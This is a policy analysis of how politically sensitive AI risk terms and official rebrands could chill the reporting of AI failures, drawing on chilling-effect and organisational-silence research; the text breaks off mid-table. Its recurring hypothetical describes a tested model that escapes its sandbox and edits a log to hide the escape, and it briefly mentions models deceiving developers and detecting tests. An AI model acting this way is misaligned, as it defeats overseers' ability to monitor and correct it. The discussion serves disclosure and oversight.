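# Chilling effects on AI safety disclosure when risk words become politically sensitive

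## What is a chilling effect, and how could it reach reports of AI failures?

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or conduct because they fear a penalty, often one that no rule imposes. Lawyers mostly use the term for laws and lawsuits that discourage speech the law allows. The concept has become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have removed or replaced several words for AI and its dangers since 2025. If a phrase such as "AI safety" becomes politically unwelcome, people who find failures in AI models may stop reporting them, report them under a milder name, or carry on as before.

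Suppose an evaluator works at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the small division of the US Commerce Department that tests new AI models. A model she is testing escapes its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and then edits a log file to make the escape harder to see. In her report, she could accurately call this "loss of control" or "deceptive behaviour". "Containment fault" is also defensible, though it draws attention to the sandbox rather than the model. "Security finding" would be true but would tell the reader almost nothing about what happened.

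Political appointees may be among the readers when evaluators at CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, report AI failures. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to two political appointees, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said that CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that its findings "could be altered or muted" to suit the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

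A chilling effect could occur without anyone at the White House asking for softer wording. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump has called people who still use the term "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". An evaluator could guess from this that he might also react badly to the phrase "loss of control".

### Chilling, silence and incidents

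*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) treats chilling as a form of social conformity, in which people who are unsure where they stand follow whatever norm seems to apply. Penney also describes the more familiar legal account, in which surveillance or censorship deters people from using their rights. On the conformity account, people sometimes censor themselves, but more often they change what they say to fit in. This predicts that an evaluator would more often reword a failure as a "containment fault" than leave it out of her report.

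Organisational silence occurs when employees across a workplace withhold concerns because they think speaking up is dangerous or futile. Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational Silence* (2000) introduced the idea and traced such silence to managers' beliefs and organisational structure. People are more likely to speak up when doing so is neither "useless" nor "dangerous", in Morrison and Milliken's words, as quoted in Ethical Systems' *speak up and call out culture*.

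Employees often withhold concerns for reasons unrelated to politics. Milliken and two colleagues asked 40 employees of knowledge companies about concerns at work, and most had some they had not raised with their supervisors. The third most common reason was the belief that raising them would change nothing, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. The sample is small, but any claim that politics has silenced AI testers needs to allow for this background level of withholding. It also needs evidence that the testers had something to report. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, reserves "silence" for the withholding of input, which excludes people with nothing to say, so an empty incident log proves little by itself.

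The risk vocabulary is the set of words that name a kind of harm or failure, such as "bias", "loss of control", or "misalignment" (when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). A government can change these words without changing the name of the technology itself, and vice versa.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its intended limits. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. Official definitions draw the line in different places, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, show:

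- The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, includes "near harm" events.
- The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, requires that harm has occurred.
- The EU's AI Act also requires harm for a "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
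- California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers one kind of event in which nobody has yet come to harm. A model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition.

The sandbox escape could go into the AI Incident Database. It would fall outside the EU definition, and outside California's too if the evaluator had built the test to provoke deception. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Whether anyone hears of an escape that injured nobody therefore depends largely on whether the people who saw it choose to report it, and a chilling effect would make them less likely to do so.

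### Who reads a report of a failure

A safety disclosure is any report to managers, regulators, other companies or the public about a model's failure or hazard. Most disclosures go through one of six channels.

| Channel | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Staff and testers at the developer | Managers, safety teams, company lawyers |
| System card, which sets out a model's test results, hazards and safeguards | The developer | Customers, researchers, journalists, officials |
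| Report to a regulator | The developer and, for high-risk systems in the EU, also the organisation that uses the system | National authorities or the EU's AI Office; in California, the Office of Emergency Services |
| Publication of a government tester | CAISSI, or Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Senior officials, legislators, developers, the public |
| Securities filing | A company that sells shares to the public | Investors and the securities regulator |
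| Whistleblowing | A current or former employee | A regulator, a legislator or a journalist |

Reports to regulators have the firmest deadlines. The EU Act gives companies 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But outsiders may never see these reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that reports under the EU Act go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. For most AI systems in use, the public learns of a failure only if someone chooses to talk about it.

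Incentives also differ by channel. Politicians may read system cards, so a developer that wants government contracts has some reason to keep their language bland. Securities filings partly create the opposite incentive, because investors can sue if a company omits a material risk. The same company could therefore soften a hazard in one document and spell it out in another. Whistleblowing carries the greatest personal danger, and fear can affect how people disclose information without stopping them. For example, the two former officials in the ABC News story spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre.

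### Six filters between a failure and the public record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and is detectable.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
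6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

An incident has to pass all six filters, so its chance of entering the record is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆, where each *p* is the chance of passing one filter after passing those before it. With an illustrative 80% chance at every filter, about 26 incidents in 100 would reach the record. If a sensitive word lowered the chance to 60% at three of the filters, only about 11 would, so the record would lose more than half of its incidents without anyone suppressing reports on a large scale.

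Wording matters least at the detection stage, provided that software does the monitoring. However, Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Wording can also determine which tests exist, if a team struggles to get funding for work on "misalignment".

The choice of word can determine whether an event is attributed to the AI. Once the evaluator writes "containment fault", the escape is treated as a sandbox problem, which an engineer may fix before closing the file. Nobody has lied, but the event no longer counts as an AI failure. Word choice also affects recording, because an investigator who later searches the files will find only the terms that someone typed. A tester who expects a hostile reader may also resolve the issue in conversation and write nothing down. Fear has its most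 direct effect at disclosure, when someone has to decide whether to share the record outside the organization.

Which incidents get recorded depends on habits that have little to do with politics. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors read an article about an incident and then submit it, but some use keyword alerts. An alert for "artificial intelligence" will miss a federal document that uses only "Super Intelligence". The OECD's monitor should be less affected by such changes in wording because it uses language models to sort clusters of news stories.

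Both databases rely on news coverage, which may matter more than any keyword. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims, argues that the news favours incidents that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful, so databases probably miss technical incidents in which nobody died. Giving such an incident a bland name would make it even less newsworthy.

California's test for whether a developer must report an event that has not yet caused harm depends on whether the model used "deceptive techniques". A developer that describes the edited log as "inconsistent logging" has, in effect, argued that the event is not reportable. The legal answer depends on what the model did, not on the label, but the developer is the first to classify the event.

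### Four kinds of pressure on words

A terminology ban is an instruction to stop using a word, or a practice of penalising documents that contain it. The ban doesn't include a replacement, so the writer has to find one or drop the subject.

A terminology mandate specifies which term to use instead. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella reports that it applies across the executive branch and covers reports, websites and correspondence. Its direct effect on safety disclosure is limited because it renames the technology but not the hazards. The evaluator could comply and still write "loss of control of a Super Intelligence system". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order also leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

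The order's indirect reach is harder to judge. It binds only federal agencies, yet Elon Musk has said he will rename SpaceXAI, his company, to match, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That could be the kind of conformity Penney describes, but it could equally be marketing.

Governments can also rename an institution without telling anyone which words to use. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and CAISSI in autumn 2026. None of the new names includes the word "safety". Staff may take this as a sign of which findings their superiors want, or they may keep running the same tests.

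The remaining kind of pressure is keyword screening, in which officials search funding proposals for listed words and reject or delay those that contain them. This affects research before there is any incident to report. An applicant who knows the list can reword the proposal and do the same work, but one who does not may lose the grant and never run the test that would have found the failure.

### Silence, relabelling or no change

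Each kind of pressure can end in one of three ways. The evaluator may leave the escape out of her report (silence), describe it as a "containment fault" (relabelling), or call it "loss of control", as she would have done two years earlier, and send the report to her superiors.

These outcomes are easy to confuse from outside. Either silence or relabelling would produce a steep fall in how often "AI safety" appears in an agency's documents. Counting incidents instead has a different problem. Mengesha and colleagues stress that raw counts mix the willingness to report with the scale of AI use and the rate of harm per use. If a chilling effect cut the share of incidents that reached the record from 26% to 16% while the true number of incidents doubled, the count would still rise by almost a quarter.

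Relabelling an incident does little damage if the report still describes what the model did and under what conditions, because a careful reader can still work out what happened. It does a great deal of damage when the new label shifts the fault from the model to the sandbox, since the public record of model failures then looks the same as if the person reporting it had said nothing.

It is also hard to tell whether a chilling effect caused a silence, and CAISSI's halt in publishing is an example. One director lasted only days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and other staff left. The centre also has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Any of these could stop publication even if no one was afraid to use a particular word. The president did not sign the "Super Intelligence" order until the end of September, but Congress was already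 asking in August why the reports had stopped, so the order cannot have caused the halt. The renaming of 2025 or some other pressure still could have.

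## Which AI words have become politically sensitive, and through what official acts?

In the United States and Britain, the words that have lost official favour since 2025 are mainly "AI safety", "responsible AI", "AI fairness", "misinformation" and, from September 2026, "artificial intelligence" itself. Sometimes officials deleted a category of risk from a document, which could leave the evaluator at CAISSI without an obvious heading for a finding. At other times they renamed an office or the technology but kept every heading she needs.

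| Date | Act | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President Vance's speech in Paris | No document |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | The name of an institution, and its remit on bias |
| March 2025 | New agreement for partners of the US AI Safety Institute | Risk categories |
| April 2025 | White House budget office memo on federal use of AI | The names of two risk categories, now merged |
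| 3 June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI | The name of an institution |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Risk categories |
| 23 July 2025 | Order on "woke AI" | The meaning of a risk category, "bias" |
| 29 May 2026 | The US consortium drops "Safety" | The name of an institution |
| 29 September 2026 | Order on "Super Intelligence" | The name of the technology |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | The name of an institution |

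### What earlier administrations preferred

Trump and Biden both used "safe" and "secure" in official AI policy before such words became politically sensitive. In December 2020, during his first term, Trump signed an order on "trustworthy" AI in government that called for agencies' systems to be "safe, secure, and resilient". President Biden's main order on AI was the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The first of its eight principles is that AI "must be safe and secure" (Federal Register, 2023). On Biden's instructions, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops voluntary technical standards, created a consortium with "Safety" in its name. It started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, according to The National.

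That vocabulary was political too. A company that wanted to work with the consortium had some reason to present its research as safety research, whatever it had called the work before. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they accused of imposing "radical left-wing ideas" on AI development, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Biden had told agencies which qualities to aim for but had not told anyone to stop using a word, and deletions began in 2025.

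### Paris and London, February 2025

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill a young industry and that American AI had to stay free of ideological bias. He also warned governments to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, since the rules may benefit the incumbent more than the public. Vance added that he was not dismissing all concerns about safety.

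Officials now knew how the vice president reacted to the word "safety", though the speech changed no rule and removed no category. If chilling is largely conformity, as Penney argues, that knowledge alone could change what people write.

Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name matched a focus on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work would not change.

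That assurance is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of bias, because the institute's 2023 founding plan included AI's effects on society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to the exclusion for this reason. The British act was therefore mostly a change of name, though it also removed one risk category. Some observers took the timing as a sign that Britain was seeking favour with the United States. The British government never gave that as a reason, and it might have chosen "security" anyway if it wanted to interest defence and intelligence officials in AI testing.

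### The American institute and its partners, spring 2025

The clearest deletion of risk words came in the cooperative research and development agreement that sets out what the government and members of the NIST consortium each contribute. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in WIRED that NIST had sent members a new version, which removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST sought from members. It also dropped work on tracing where digital content comes from and on labelling synthetic content, both of which help people spot deepfakes. NIST instead asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

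This was a narrow deletion of risk categories. Members could still use the old words in their own papers, but they no longer had a government partner asking for that kind of work. The head of one nonprofit that worked with the institute told Knight that rewriting the plan had probably been necessary for the institute to survive, so at least one of the people affected saw the new wording as protective.

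Unlike the three deleted phrases, the word "bias" stayed in the agreement, but its meaning changed. Under the old agreement, members were to help find and fix models that discriminated by gender, race, age or wealth. Under the new one, they were to reduce political bias. A count of "bias" in NIST documents before and after March 2025 might therefore show no change, even though the word had come to refer to a different failure.

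By contrast, a second American change that spring replaced the terms but kept much of the substance. Under Biden, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money and buy technology, had required extra precautions for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Its April 2025 memo merged the two categories into "high-impact AI". Agencies still had to test such systems before using them and monitor them afterwards. An official whose system failed could no longer file it as "safety-impacting", but could still file it as "high-impact".

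On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security for too long, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge was strange because the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. Its standards were voluntary, and companies submitted their models by agreement.

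Lutnick's tasks for CAISI broke less with the past than his rhetoric did. He wanted the centre to test for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign adversaries' AI systems. He also wanted it to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. The announcement renamed the institution and narrowed its public purpose towards national security, much as Kyle had done in Britain. It did not bar staff from reporting that an American model had deceived its testers, but Lutnick did not list such deception among the things they should look for.

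### The Action Plan and "woke AI", July 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan aimed to examine and remove onerous regulations that hinder American leadership in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Many companies use this voluntary guide, first published in 2023, to organise their risk work, so the deletions can affect practice well outside the government.

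NIST's 2024 companion to the framework, on generative AI, lists risks under twelve headings. If Commerce applied the instruction there, the most affected headings would be "information integrity," which covers misinformation, and "environmental impacts," which covers the energy that models use. "Harmful bias" might also be affected, depending on how much of it an editor counted as DEI. A company that uses the headings as a checklist could then stop recording such failures, even if no one there was afraid to record them.

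The stated reason was free speech. Officials wrote in the plan that government policy should not interfere with free expression, and that the AI that agencies buy should reflect truth instead of "social engineering agendas". This reasoning does not apply to a model that escapes its sandbox. In the same plan, officials also called for research into AI interpretability and control, evaluations of national security risks in the most advanced models, and federal guidance on responding to AI incidents. These measures make it hard to read the plan as a general attack on risk language.

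Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" the same day. It applies to the large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. These must follow two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments. Trump argued that ideology had made models inaccurate. One of his examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings when asked to draw them. Google's Gemini had made this error, and Google suspended its ability to draw people in 2024 as a result.

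The order redefined a risk category by treating DEI itself as the source of distortion, and it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among DEI's concepts. A vendor whose contract is ended for a breach may have to pay the cost of removing the model. A developer might find that its model rates identical job applications lower when the names sound African American. If it reports the problem and describes the correction, a hostile reader could take the correction for the kind of manipulation that the order forbids. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued in August 2025 that the order would push companies to give up work that makes their models less biased and more accurate.

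Although the order penalises some findings about bias, it also rewards some openness about how models work. Vendors can meet part of its requirements by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or evaluations.

### The consortium loses "Safety", May 2026

By spring 2026 NIST's consortium was one of the few federal bodies that still had "safety" in an AI title. On 29 May NIST announced that the consortium would be called the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The change was meant "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals", which include innovation and adoption, and NIST described the reorientation as necessary for carrying out the Action Plan. The National reported that the consortium would "continue some of its previous work", with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, and that NIST invited new organisations to join. The larger change had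 come fourteen months earlier, when the members' agreement lost risk categories but the consortium kept its name.

A few days after that announcement, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he takes credit for "accelerating responsible AI adoption", although NIST had struck the phrase "responsible AI" from its agreement. The White House fact sheet on the order gives the administration's goal as deploying the "best and safest tech". A general ban on "safe" or "responsible" therefore seems unlikely. The administration seems to object to "AI safety" as the name of a field and a political cause, but not to the adjective "safe". Lower-level officials may not be able to tell the difference, so their safest course is to avoid both terms.

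### The order of 29 September 2026

Trump had tried out "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly the week before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then polled his Truth Social followers, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". According to the same article, the order cites no other consultation. *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (Newsroom America, 2026) instead places the poll on X and includes "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence" among the choices.

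In the order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump justifies the change by saying that today's systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence, so the old name understates what they can do. He does not cite safety, regulation or ideology as a reason.

The order binds executive departments and agencies, and only "to the maximum extent permitted by law". It does not bind Congress, the courts, state governments or private companies. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives who visited the White House that day signed a separate accord. Stanciuc describes six of their signatures on a page that Trump posted with the order. This may be why some readers thought the companies had also agreed to use the new word.

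Except for statutes, the order covers all official papers, including policy documents and public statements, so a CAISSI test report plainly falls under it. Regulations, contracts, grants and archival records from before the order stay as they are.

webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes a clause of the order that goes further than a terminology mandate normally would, saying that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Read strictly, the clause bans the old terms as well as requiring the new ones. It is unclear what refusing to acknowledge a word would involve. An agency could hardly reject a company's incident report for using the term "AI", since the statutes under which agencies act use it too. The more modest reading, that officials should not use the old words in their own documents, fits the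 rest of the order better.

The order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now, because it gives "Super Intelligence" the existing federal statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, warns that problems could arise if federal usage diverges from state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes. Dickey also expects that organisations will have to keep track of both terms, which will sometimes mean the same thing and sometimes not.

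The borrowed definition is supposed to be temporary. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to send Congress a proposed legal definition of Super Intelligence, along with possible changes to how existing statutes refer to AI. It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline of 28 November 2026. Giella, writing eight days after the deadline, still gave the borrowed definition. The proposal could matter more than the order itself, since a narrower definition might move some systems out of federal law. Until Congress acts, a late or missing draft doesn't affect anyone who has to report an incident.

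The order bans no words for risk, though an official following it would presumably have to write "SI safety" instead of "AI safety". But "superintelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton noted in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) before Trump signed the order. In the industry it usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, and people who worry about losing control of AI have used it for years to name what they fear. On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a plan by two progressive members of Congress to ban superintelligence. Six days later, the same word became the official federal name for all AI systems, including software that recommends films.

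So the order does make one risk term less precise by broadening its meaning. A federal analyst who wants to warn about superintelligence in the old sense now needs another phrase or a footnote. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this. Some experts find the new name more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). On 4 December, Trump himself told reporters that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

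### How far agencies have complied

Giella reports that officials have mostly complied, though unevenly. The State Department went furthest. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extends the new term to emails, speeches and official titles but exempts legal language and historical records. NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention facilities.

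Other agencies were slower to adopt the new term or used it incorrectly. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the Pentagon announced a project in the old terminology the day after the order, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview that same week. It also reports that the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word and that recent press releases from the Department of Health and Human Services did not use the new language. In December Giella found a State Department page that introduced its subject as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement of awards for "Super Intelligence for science" had "AI" in their descriptions.

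Some of this is probably allowed. Energy Department guidance from 14 October tells staff they need not update published material, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban 'AI' Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026). A web page can therefore legitimately mix the two terms if some of its text is old, and researchers are unlikely to rename a project mid-grant. The remaining lapses look more like slow paperwork than defiance. They are also weak evidence against widespread fear, because frightened press offices would have replaced the old term within days.

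The pressure has grown since the order. On 27 October Trump criticised The Wall Street Journal for not using "SI" and promised to remove "artificial intelligence" from relevant documents "and everything else". He did not explain how he could enforce this outside the government. MIT Technology Review raised the concern that the term was becoming a test of political loyalty. In such a test, using the word shows which side the writer is on, whether or not it describes anything, and this makes the choice harder for a civil servant who only wants to describe a failure accurately.

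Politicians outside the federal executive branch have begun to treat the term as politically sensitive. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for models at or close to actual superintelligence. California, which receives the most detailed legal reports on advanced models, and the federal centre that tests those models now have contradictory instructions about what to call them.

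### Whose interests does "AI safety" serve?

Vance's remark about incumbents has an older argument behind it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had two groups of supporters, Baptists who sincerely disapproved of drink and bootleggers who profited when the legal shops closed. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, applied this to the AI debate in June 2023. He argued that the people sincerely worried about AI are the Baptists, and that the heads of large AI companies are the bootleggers, who want the government to protect them from start-ups and freely available models. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made a similar accusation that autumn.

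The economic argument is sound but incomplete. Testing, audits and legal advice cost roughly the same whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand, so compliance weighs more heavily on small firms. It is also suggestive that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license the most powerful models, at a time when his company had a clear lead.

Critics of the regulatory capture charge have several replies. Legislators can exempt small firms, as California did in SB 53. When David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the company had supported the bill's exemption for firms with under $500 million in annual revenue. The large companies have also fought safety rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed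 SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Some people who raise the alarm also have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, answered Ng by noting that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger.

Researchers on the political left have made a similar complaint. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued that talk of hypothetical superhuman AI drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They wanted more rules for large firms, where Andreessen wanted fewer, but they agreed with him that the firms gained from talk of catastrophe.

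The capture argument explains only part of the American record. It is a reason to distrust "AI safety" when a market leader uses the phrase to ask for licences, but not to delete "fairness", "misinformation" or "climate change" from a risk framework, because incumbents were not using those words to keep out competitors. For those words, the administration relied on its separate argument about free speech and ideology.

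The argument is also about rules, and it is much weaker when applied to reports of failures. Lobbying for licensing may give a company an advantage over its rivals, but publishing evidence of its own model misbehaving gives those rivals, and any future litigants, something to use against it. A frightening test result can, however, also advertise how powerful the model is. Sacks did not distinguish between lobbying and disclosure. He made his accusation in response to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had described his fear of what the company was building and mentioned results from its latest system card, including signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

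## How does pressure on words turn into silence?

None of the official acts since 2025 forbids reporting that an AI model has failed. If a sandbox escape never appears in a CAISI report, the evaluator or someone above her left it out. Lawyers and psychologists have several explanations for such omissions, which overlap a good deal but suggest different ways to get people to report failures again.

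### Fear of a penalty

Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) gives the standard legal explanation. Courts make mistakes, so someone who knows that what he wants to say is lawful may still worry that a court will decide otherwise. He may also worry about having to pay for a long defence. A rational speaker weighs these risks against the benefit of speaking, and sometimes keeps quiet. Schauer's list of penalties, as Penney quotes it, includes prison, fines, civil liability and the loss of a government benefit, which could arguably mean a research grant or a federal contract.

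Schauer accepted that laws are meant to stop people from doing what they forbid, but he objected when a law also stopped people from doing what it allowed. A federal official who no longer writes "artificial intelligence" is following the order of September 2026. The order has a chilling effect if she also stops writing "loss of control", which it doesn't mention.

Penney's main objection is that people rarely behave like this. They often don't know the law, and they seldom calculate the consequences. One review of deterrence research found "modest to negligible" effects. Much of that research is about crime, though, and an evaluator whose superiors read her drafts is in a different position. She knows who could punish her and roughly how soon. Penney accepts that deterrence works better when a threat is personal, immediate and likely to be carried out.

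### Fear of standing out

Penney bases his conformity account partly on a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but in the dark it seemed to drift. People tested alone gave widely varying answers. Those who answered aloud in groups of three converged on a shared figure, and they stuck to it when Sherif later tested them alone.

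An evaluator who copies her colleagues' phrase "containment fault" may likewise come to believe it is the right term. She would not feel censored, and she would truthfully answer no to a survey question about whether she censors herself.

Conformity can also reinforce itself. In what political scientists call the spiral of silence, people who think they are in a minority stop talking, which makes their view look even rarer than it is. Having several audiences makes this worse. Penney cites work on social media users who say less because they cannot tell what each audience expects. CAISSI's evaluators face the same uncertainty about their audiences.

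Legal scholars have begun to consider changes in wording as well as silence. In the abstract of a 2025 article, reproduced on LexBlog, law professor Helen Norton writes that fearful speakers often "express themselves less—or express themselves differently".

The conformity theory's weakness is that it fits almost anything. Penney uses it to explain silence, blandness and even online abuse, in groups where abuse is normal. Testing the theory requires stating the norm in advance. Conformity should produce more disclosure at an AI company where researchers win respect by publishing alarming results, and less at a government office whose name has just lost the word "safety". The same political pressure could therefore have opposite effects on two evaluators doing the same job.

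### Silence that needs no politics

People dislike delivering bad news even when they have nothing to do with it. *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, a 1970 paper by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, showed this by asking students at the University of Georgia to tell another student that he had an important phone call. When the call supposedly brought good news, the students tended to say so. When it brought bad news, they tended to mention only the call. A report that says only "security finding" leaves out the important part in much the same way.

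People seem reluctant to deliver bad news partly because they are being watched. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson found in 1987 that people hesitated longer before telling someone he had failed a test than before telling him he had passed, but only when he could see them. This suggests that anonymous reporting could help, although a student in a laboratory has far less to lose than an employee.

Employees also learn whether to speak up from how their managers react. Morrison and Milliken argued in 2000 that silence often begins with managers who dislike being criticized. Such managers tend to believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They keep decisions to themselves and set up few channels for complaints. Employees discuss their experiences with each other, and even those who have never tried speaking up decide against it.

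The same two researchers and Patricia Hewlin then asked people what they had held back. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), the source of the 40 interviews mentioned earlier, 34 of the 40 employees recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Twelve had feared that others would label them or think badly of them, 11 had feared damaging a relationship, 10 had thought speaking up would change nothing, and nine had feared retaliation. Each count differs from the next by only one person, so the order means little, but ordinary social worries came up at least as often as fear of punishment. People may therefore avoid a word that is safe to use if it would make them sound like a certain kind of person.

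The interviews have obvious limits. People were recalling their own silences, perhaps flatteringly, and nobody checked whether the concerns were justified.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the beliefs behind such silence in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), a set of four studies that began with interviews at a large technology company. They identified five unspoken rules:

- Don't criticise something the boss may have helped to create.
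- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

People who believed these rules kept quiet more often, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for their personalities and their bosses' behavior. The rule about solid data is a particular problem for AI testing. A model may escape its sandbox once and then behave perfectly in the next hundred runs. The evaluator has seen something important, but she can't reproduce it or say how to fix it.

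### Would a clearer rule help?

Suppose the Commerce Department told CAISSI's staff in writing that the "Super Intelligence" order changes only the technology's name and that they may describe hazards in any words they like. Apart from Penney, who discusses how precise laws should be, these writers say little about such a notice, but their theories imply different results.

| Account | What holds people back | What a clearer rule should do |
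|---|---|---|
| Schauer | The risk of a mistaken penalty | Free people to say whatever the rule allows |
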